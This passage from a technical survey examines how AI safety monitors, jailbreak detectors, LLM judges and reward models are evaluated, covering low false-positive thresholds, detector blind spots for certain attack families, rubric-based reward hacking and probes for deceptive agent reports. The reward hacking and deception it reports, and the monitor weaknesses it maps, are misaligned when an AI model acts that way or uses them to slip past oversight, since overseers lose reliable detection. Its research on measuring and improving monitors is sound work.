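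Abbasi and colleagues calculate precision at each threshold with Bayes' rule, using a chosen prevalence instead of the test set's own, and then average as usual. They report results for prevalences of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. This makes test sets with different prevalences comparable but doesn't remove the statistical uncertainty. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare. It also notes that if one scorer's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, AUC and average precision rank the two in the same order, so the choice between these metrics matters only when the curves cross.

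### Spectrum effects

Using Bayes' rule to adjust for prevalence assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. *HALLMARK* makes this assumption when it concludes that its ranking of tools holds at any prevalence. Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that the assumption often fails. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the people tested, so they change if the mix of people changes. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of a stomach infection, attributes changes in sensitivity to the severity of the disease and changes in specificity to other conditions that resemble it.

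Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's accuracy can differ between populations. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous trait, such as blood sugar or blood pressure. A test measures the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cut-off. The more people near the cut-off, the worse the test performs. In two of their simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the trait followed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when sick and healthy people formed two separate groups.

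They also cite a documented case in which another exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 and only 3.8 in those with 141–240. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be correct 65% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. Applying Bayes' rule with one average likelihood ratio would give the wrong probability for both groups.

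Such effects are common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. They warn in particular about studies that compare hospital patients who clearly have a disease with people who clearly don't. A monitor's test set has the same weakness if it contains only blatant attacks and ordinary requests.

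Abbasi and colleagues measured a spectrum effect by varying only the proportion of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to confuse with attacks. With the prevalence of attacks fixed at 2%, the detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Since neither the attacks nor the threshold changed, the false-positive rate must have varied more than threefold. When they tested their trained detectors on a second benchmark, the AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested on that second benchmark.

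### How training changes the cases

Selection and training change both how common good responses are and the mix of bad ones. In the earlier example with exploits, nearly all the bad responses left after best-of-64 are exploits, so a threshold that rejected 99% of bad responses before selection accepts nearly all of those that remain.

Several 2026 studies measured this change for rewards based on rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "states that the patient should call an ambulance". A language model acting as a judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it credits. A false positive is a criterion that the judge credits but the response doesn't meet. Researchers can detect false positives by having stronger judges check the same criteria.

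Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. They trained it with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and compared each judge's decisions with those of three frontier models. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. The strong judge wrongly credited about 5% in each field.

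During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. They counted a credit as wrong if all three frontier models rejected it. The table shows the share of wrong credits:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

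Changes in the error rate among new credits are more informative than the rate itself. A judge that makes random errors will credit some criteria at one checkpoint and not at the next, so new credits contain more errors than credits in general. But random errors would not make the rate rise over training, as it did under the weak judge. By the end, about two of every three new medical credits from that judge were wrong. The score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it was still rising at the last checkpoint.

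Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the wrong credits by type. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response left unsaid, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Training therefore made existing kinds of error more frequent rather than creating new ones, so testing a judge before training may already reveal the errors that training will exploit. However, each setting had only one training run, and the three frontier models may share some of the judges' mistakes.

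Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern in an eight-billion-parameter policy that they trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on questions from a different source. A stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The gap between the two grew from 29 points to as much as 44. At step 600, the two judges' decisions on individual criteria were:

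| | Stronger judge accepts | Stronger judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge credits | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Training judge rejects | 2.5% | 9.8% |

If the stronger judge is right, the training judge has a sensitivity of 95%, a false-positive rate of 81% and a precision of 53%. Training did not cause all of the gap between the judges, which was already large at the start. But a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors may have changed as the policy changed, but they consider this explanation less likely because late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

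To fix this, they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the share of all criteria that were wrongly credited from 41.5% to 37.9%. The false-positive rate hardly changed, at 79%, so most of the improvement came from the policy meeting more criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the same physician-written criteria, which were not part of the reward, to grade responses from before and after training. Before training, on about a quarter of these criteria, a judge from the same model family as the training judge gave a pass where a judge from another family gave a fail. After training, this happened on nearly half. The errors had therefore spread to criteria that the policy was never trained on.

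### Rubrics that omit what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking the three frontier models to compare responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when they weren't. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

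One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it can mislead. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics.

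*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, because meeting several easy criteria can compensate for missing the most important one. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Across all the medical questions, the score on ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. Adding up the criteria therefore accounts for about a third of the loss.

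Judges can disagree widely when they have no rubric. In the same study, two judges compared science answers from before and after training without seeing any criteria. One preferred the untrained policy in 1% of the pairs it decided, and the other in 90%. A check from outside the rubric is still necessary, because a judge's false-positive rate covers only the listed criteria.

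## How monitors with high AUC perform at low false-positive rates

Most of the examples so far of a high AUC with poor sensitivity at the chosen threshold used invented scores. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both AUC and sensitivity on real monitors. A few years earlier, privacy researchers had argued for measuring both.

### The argument from privacy research

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such an attack gives each record a score, and the positives are the members of the training set. Most researchers had graded these attacks by accuracy or AUC, but Carlini and colleagues argued that neither shows whether an attack threatens anyone's privacy. They compared two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people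 with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

A real membership inference attack had a similar problem. The attack guesses that a model was trained on the records it fits best. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time when half of the test records were members of the training set. Of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Of the 1% it rated least likely, none were. The attack was therefore good at recognizing non-members but useless for confidently identifying members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

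Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting sensitivity at false-positive rates of 0.1% or below, as many areas of computer security already did, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Later privacy research adopted this approach. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats sensitivity and partial AUC at low false-positive rates as its main results and reports AUC only for comparison with earlier work. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks had an AUC of about 0.81, but the new attack's sensitivity at very low false-positive rates was much higher, at 2.76%.

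Monitors, like privacy attacks, should be evaluated at low false-positive rates, but they need a much higher sensitivity to be useful. A privacy attack with a sensitivity of 2.76% succeeds because exposing even a few people with near certainty does harm, while a monitor that caught only 2.76% of harmful items would be nearly worthless.

### A usefulness requirement fixed in advance

Gao tested monitors in four settings. In one, the monitor had to distinguish high-stakes requests from others, using data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). In the others, it had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instruction (the AgentDojo benchmark), and whether a web agent would fail at its task. The results below are for monitors that combine a probe on the model's activations with a classifier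 that uses only visible information, such as the text.

| Setting | AUC | Caught at the 5% operating point | Actual false-positive rate | Caught at the 10% operating point | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Attacks on an agent | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| Web-agent failures | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

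None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% sensitivity at both operating points. Gao does not present 80% as a universal standard, but set it before analyzing any operating point, so nobody could lower it after seeing a monitor reach 78%.

The 64% figure was measured at an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%, not 5%. Gao chose each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false-positive rate on new items from the same source would stay within the limit. For high-stakes requests, there were only 69 negative items, and the only threshold that met this condition at 5% was the highest of their scores. The monitor caught 74% at an actual rate of 2.3%, so it would have caught at least that many at an actual rate of 5%. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from having so few items with which to guarantee the limit. In the web-agent setting, there were too few negatives to guarantee the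 limit at any threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms.

The monitor for refusals had 372 negatives, so a cautious threshold explains less of its failure. When Gao aimed for a 5% false-positive rate without guaranteeing it, the probe alone still caught only 75% of refusals.

In the agent setting, detection at a fixed false-positive rate depended heavily on whether false alarms were counted per attempt or per case. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten is 40%, so keeping the rate for whole cases at 5% requires a much higher threshold. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at a 5% false-positive rate for whole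 cases. In a later check at the same rate, the text-based classifier caught 36% with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. The sample is small, and the 38 positive cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

A monitor with a high AUC can still perform poorly when few false alarms are acceptable, for several reasons. It may detect few true positives at low false-positive rates, which are at the left end of the ROC curve. Its threshold may produce more false alarms in use than in testing. Its AUC may also be an average over kinds of items on which it performs very differently.

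### The shape of the curve

A monitor with a high AUC can have low sensitivity at a low false-positive rate even when its ROC curve has an ordinary shape. If the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor needs an AUC of 0.961 to catch 80% of positives at a 5% false-positive rate, 0.987 at a 1% rate, and 0.997 at a 0.1% rate. Under the same assumptions, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 falls just short of Gao's requirement.

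Two other studies report both AUC and sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several kinds of probe on one eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each on held-out examples similar to its training data and on data of a different kind. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes for detecting deceptive reports by agents, such as an agent's claim to have deleted emails when it had deleted none. The last column of this table gives the sensitivity expected at the same AUC and false-positive rate if scores for positive and negative examples were normally distributed with equal spread.

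| Monitor | AUC | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Expected from AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 48% |
| Refusals (Gao) | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 57% |
| High stakes, attention probe, familiar data (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.996 | 1% | 94% | 92% |
| The same probe, new data | 0.755 | 1% | 7% | 9% |
| High stakes, last-token probe, familiar data (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.968 | 1% | 68% | 62% |
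| High stakes, difference-of-means probe, familiar data (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.962 | 1% | 40% | 57% |
| Deceptive reports (Zhang, Yan and colleagues) | 0.979 | 1% | 19% | 71% |
| The same probe | 0.979 | 2% | 57% | 79% |

In several rows, the measured sensitivity is close to or above the expected sensitivity. Gao's two monitors did better than their AUCs would suggest. The attention probe's AUC fell far enough on new data to account for its drop in sensitivity from 94% to 7%. In these cases, AUC would not have misled a reader who knew how high it must be for a monitor to work well at a 1% false-positive rate.

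The other rows show that a probe with a high AUC can still miss many positives at a low false-positive rate. The last-token and difference-of-means probes have nearly the same AUC, 0.968 and 0.962, but one caught 68% of high-stakes requests and the other 40%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe for deceptive reports caught barely a quarter as many as its AUC would suggest. At 2%, it caught three times as many as it had at 1%. A few honest transcripts must therefore have scored above most of the deceptive ones, possibly because the probe scores a transcript by its highest-scoring token, so a single misleading token can put an honest transcript near the top.

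A small difference in AUC can also come with a large difference in sensitivity. On high-stakes requests, adding the probe to Gao's text classifier raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but sensitivity at the 5% operating point rose from 38% to 64%. Sensitivity can rise even when AUC falls. When Gao trained a probe for refusals to maximize partial AUC over false-positive rates up to 10%, its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% operating point, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is weak evidence for training on partial AUC, since Gao had already seen the test results, and a version that targeted 5% lowered sensitivity from 72% to 57%.

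*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes for harmful content from one language model to another. The probes ranked in the same order by AUC and by sensitivity at a 10% false-positive rate, but the gaps in sensitivity were wider. On one dataset, a probe caught 82% of harmful items on the model it was built for, while a transferred probe caught 55%.

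### Thresholds that do not transfer

To limit false alarms to 5%, an operator can score a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. The limit then holds only for similar prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well it holds for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get forbidden help from a model. They ran four detectors, all of which use a model's internal signals, on four open language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

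They first set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to 500 harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. This table gives the share of real users' prompts that each detector flagged, where the intended share was 5%:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
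| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

MTK, the detector the researchers studied most closely, flagged up to 27% of real users' prompts, and GradSafe flagged 30% in one case. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, rates up to about 9% could occur by chance, but most of the rates in the table are higher. The small sample was not the main problem, because setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts produced fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts than from Dolly to either one.

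MTK and the linear probe gave curated prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. A threshold that flags 5% of curated prompts is therefore too low for real traffic. Both detectors had also used some Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably widened the gap.

A threshold that is too low also makes a detector look more sensitive than it is. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' prompts as false alarms, it caught 57%. The detector's scores were the same in both cases, but the 96.5% came from a point on the ROC curve where the false-positive rate was 24%. AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on a threshold.

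Gao found a similar failure in the agent setting. A probe's threshold for the 10% operating point was set using 100 negative cases, with a 95% guarantee that the false-positive rate would be at most 8.9% on cases of the same kind. Such a guarantee doesn't protect against a change in the cases, and the test cases used different tasks. The probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets of cases came from the same source, the probability of so many false alarms would be about 0.2%.

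Kramár and colleagues allowed for such changes when they evaluated their probes for Gemini. They set thresholds on data that differed from the test data, so that a probe could not score well merely because its threshold fitted the test. They also tested on kinds of prompts absent from the probes' training data, including very long ones, which caused some earlier probe designs to raise too many false alarms.

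### Families of attacks

A detector's sensitivity depends on the mix of attacks, just as a medical test's depends on the mix of patients. Tehabsim and colleagues divided their attacks into twelve families and calculated AUC and sensitivity for each. They set MTK's threshold on real users' prompts. This table gives MTK's average results over the twelve families and its results for one family, SAA.

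| Model | Average AUC | Average sensitivity at 5% | Average sensitivity at 1% | AUC on SAA | Sensitivity on SAA at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57% | 13% | 0.942 | 11% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74% | 17% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 61% | 16% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55% | 37% | 0.850 | 3% |

On Llama-2, MTK's AUC was slightly higher for SAA than for the average family, but it caught only 11% of SAA prompts at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4%. If the scores of SAA and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC would give a sensitivity of over 70%. Sensitivity was much lower because SAA prompts resemble one another and get similar scores. If every prompt in a family had the same score, and that score was higher than those of 94.2% of harmless prompts, the family's AUC would be 0.942. The detector would catch none of the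 family's prompts at false-positive rates below 5.8% and all of them at higher rates. MTK's measured curve was almost as steep, reaching 100% sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

This pattern occurred with more than one detector and more than one family. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of 0.85 or higher but a sensitivity below 20% at the 5% operating point. At the 1% operating point, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. MTK's average sensitivity at this point was highest on Vicuna, where its average AUC was lowest, although its actual false-positive rate on Vicuna was 2%.

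An average can also hide a family that the detector cannot recognize. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an average AUC of 0.938 but only 0.586 on SAA, hardly better than chance, and it caught none of those prompts. The AUC for each family reveals this kind of failure and shows whether a different threshold would help. For MTK on Llama-2, accepting a few more false alarms would be enough to catch the whole family, but doing the same for SAA with the linear probe on Llama-3 would mean accepting a very large number.

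Results for a single family also depended on the detector's reference data. MTK scores a prompt by comparing the model's activations with those for 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA, none of which were in the test set, and then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, sensitivity to SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average sensitivity to the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts had almost no effect. On Mistral, adding the SAA-like prompts reduced sensitivity from 44% to 32% for SAA and from 47% to 10% for the other families.

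When the researchers drew new reference prompts at random and kept everything else the same, MTK's sensitivity to SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, while its average AUC changed little. Of about 50 random seeds, those in MTK's published version ranked first by average AUC on three of the models and second on the fourth. The published settings are therefore not typical, though Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how this happened. They recommend reporting results over several sets of reference data, with sensitivity for each family at a stated false-positive rate. Their attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so real attackers could do better than these results suggest.

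Monitors that read transcripts can have the same kind of gap. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The attacker was the agent's own user in some transcripts and an outsider in others. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on the two kinds of attack. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on attacks by outsiders, which is close to chance.

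Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised a flag, counting the flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. By this standard, all the monitors, including those with an AUC of 0.95, did poorly on attacks by users. AUC over whole transcripts gives full credit even for a flag raised after an agent has sent out stolen data.

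Kramár and colleagues measured false-positive rates separately for ordinary prompts, long prompts from random traffic, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They also measured miss rates separately for five kinds of attack. To choose a threshold, they used a weighted combination of error rates, with the most weight on false positives for prompts unrelated to cyberattacks. A single pooled rate would instead weight each kind of prompt by its share of the test set.

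### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

Many language models already refuse harmful requests, so a monitor is worth adding only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared 38 probes and similar monitors with the refusals of the 15 models being monitored. They used 2,248 requests that they or other researchers had reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. On an easier test with ordinary wording, every monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998, which gave no basis for choosing among them.

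A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so it has a single operating point and no AUC. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. A monitor could catch more than 32% of the harmful requests just by flagging more of everything, so Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then counted the harmful requests the monitor caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

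| Monitor | AUC | Harmful requests caught at matched false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 40% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that checks whether a model's activations are closer to those typical of harmful requests or of harmless ones. It is designed to read the activations at the end of the user's request. At that position, it caught fewer harmful requests than the model's own refusals did on 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch more on any of them.

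Matching false-positive rates matters because Latent Guard's published threshold gives very different results on different models. On one group of disguised requests, its miss rate on harmful requests and its false-positive rate on harmless ones added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where random flagging would give 1. On some models it missed most of the harmful requests. On others it caught many, so it would seem to work well judged by sensitivity alone, but it flagged harmless requests nearly as often.

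Comparing the monitors at a matched false-positive rate of 4.5% also changes their ranking. The linear probe had a higher AUC (0.81) than Latent Guard did just before the reply (0.78), but it caught 32% of positive cases while Latent Guard caught 44%. If the scores for positive and negative cases were normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUC of 0.78 would catch only about 27% at this false-positive rate. Latent Guard's ROC curve was therefore unusually high in this range.

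The result still depends on which harmless requests are used to set the threshold. These included 300 disguised like attacks and 236 containing alarming words. With the threshold set on all the harmless requests, the linear probe at the end of the request did about as well as the refusal. With the threshold set only on the alarming ones, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusal did. But it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests disguised like attacks, while the models refused only 4% of those. The choice of harmful requests mattered too. The refusal caught 65% of one kind but only 5% of another, on which most of the monitors did better.

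Even the 44% may overstate what Latent Guard adds. Just before the reply, a model's activations largely reflect whether it is about to refuse, and Latent Guard's scores closely followed each model's own decisions. The monitor caught 94% of the harmful requests that a typical model refused and 18% of those it answered, so its whole advantage over the model's own refusals comes from that 18%. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so the model had refused some of the "answered" requests in other words. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the monitor's gain is therefore over the list of phrases, not over the model. A monitor that follows the model's decision is also least likely to flag the requests that the model is most willing to answer.

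## How well pairwise accuracy predicts overoptimization

Measuring a monitor at its intended threshold shows directly whether it is good enough there. A reward model is harder to test, because the damage appears only after someone has optimized against it. Gao and colleagues had only weak evidence that loss on held-out pairs predicts this damage. A proper test needs many reward models, a policy optimized against each one, and a measure of each policy's quality. Researchers can then calculate how closely a metric computed before optimization tracks that quality.

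Studies usually report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the outcomes lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line prediction accounts for. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, starting each time from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model but flipping a different share of the labels. Any of the ten can serve as the gold model while the other nine act as proxies, which gives 90 combinations of proxy and gold. The researchers optimized a policy against each reward model, once by best-of-1,280 and once by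 PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as

normalized drop ratio = (gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − starting gold score)

A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy was as useful as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that optimization made the policy worse.

Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs had a Pearson correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounts for 57% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes produced policies of clearly different quality.

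These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts overoptimization, because the ten reward models differ mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained. Real reward models also differ in their training data. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the noise, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well than it did for reward models built from different base models. The estimates are also less precise than 90 combinations might suggest, because they come from only ten reward models. For PPO without a KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment but 0.48 in a later comparison that used the same reward models.

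### Other metrics on the same reward models

Wen and colleagues then collected five responses to each prompt and compared accuracy with other metrics. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations with the outcome.

| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gold score of the response that the proxy picks from five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
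| ξ, a newer measure of rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calibration error barely predicted overoptimization. One likely reason is that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would ruin its calibration without changing which responses best-of-N selects. A reward model can also be well calibrated but useless, for example if its confidence is always close to 50% and it is right about half the time.

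The third row is more surprising, since picking the best of five responses is a small version of best-of-N. It predicted the result of best-of-1,280 hardly better than accuracy did. Only about 5% of best-of-5 winners come from the top 1% of scores, compared with practically all best-of-1,280 winners, so a test with five responses rarely covers the scores that determine the result of best-of-1,280.

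How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which responses were paired. The researchers sorted the responses to each prompt by gold score and measured accuracy on pairs taken from different ranks. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when a high-ranking response was paired with a middle-ranking one, and the outcome of best-of-N when a middle-ranking response was paired with a low-ranking one.

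Wen and colleagues attribute this to how hard each method optimizes. PPO without a penalty changes the policy until the gold model ranks its responses highly, so the reward model must increasingly distinguish good responses from very good ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that errors among the best responses do the most damage. The explanation is less convincing for best-of-N, because choosing one response from 1,280 is already fairly strong selection. A more important difference may be that best-of-N can only choose among responses sampled from the starting policy, whereas PPO can move to responses that the starting policy would almost never produce.

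By contrast, taking the test responses from the policy being optimized helped little. For best-of-N, accuracy on those responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on RewardBench's own mixture of responses. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's responses and 0.61 with RewardBench's mixture.

Matching the kind of prompt was more useful, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on any other kind of prompt reached at most 0.34. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training.

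### Why reward models of similar accuracy diverge

Under one simple assumption, accuracy would tell a developer everything. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_gold and σ_noise. Then a fixed share of any gain in proxy score is real:

real share of the gain = σ_gold² / (σ_gold² + σ_noise²)

Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy numerically, but the standard formula for two correlated normal variables also gives an exact answer:

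accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan(σ_gold/σ_noise)

real share of the gain = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

About a fifth of the gain is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine-tenths at 90%. Two reward models with the same accuracy would behave identically under optimization.

Some of the measured reward models were far from this curve. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell at any KL divergence. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score eventually declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Accuracy does not distinguish independent normal noise from other kinds of error, but such noise cannot cause a decline, so some of the errors must have been of another kind, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that were larger among poor responses.

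### Sixteen ways to test fourteen reward models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, replaced the synthetic setting with mathematics problems, where a correctness check can substitute for the true reward, and used 14 publicly available reward models. Nine were ordinary reward models, and five were process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

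To summarize each reward model's behavior in one number, they ran best-of-N up to N = 1,024 on 500 problems and fitted the parabola from the 2022 experiment. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence, f(x) the true reward when the true reward itself does the selecting, and g(x) the true reward when the reward model does. The degree of overoptimization is

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

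where k is the largest value of x in the experiment. A reward model that selects as well as the true reward has γ = 0, and one whose selections bring no improvement has γ = 1. With correctness as the true reward and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

Despite its name, γ measures the total shortfall, whether or not performance declines. Suppose f(x) = x and k = 2. A reward model with g(x) = x/2 gives half the possible improvement at every point and never gets worse. One with g(x) = x(1 − 0.375x) does better at first, peaks at x = 1.33 and loses a quarter of its peak gain by x = 2. Both have γ = 0.5, but only the second is overoptimized in the usual sense.

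Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needs fewer and would still predict it. They compared 16 designs, including the mathematics part of RewardBench and a version of RM-Bench. The r² between a design's scores and γ ranged from 0.009 to 0.943. The table shows ten of the designs, with correctness as the true reward. The first row is RewardBench's design and the fifth is RM-Bench's.

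| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Score | r², MetaMATH policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | One from GPT-4 without preference training | Correct one wins | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human-written | One from a random model | Correct one wins | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Correct one wins | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One in three styles | Correct one beats all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
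| One in three styles | One in three styles | Share of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from various models | Correct one beats all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | Share of nine pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
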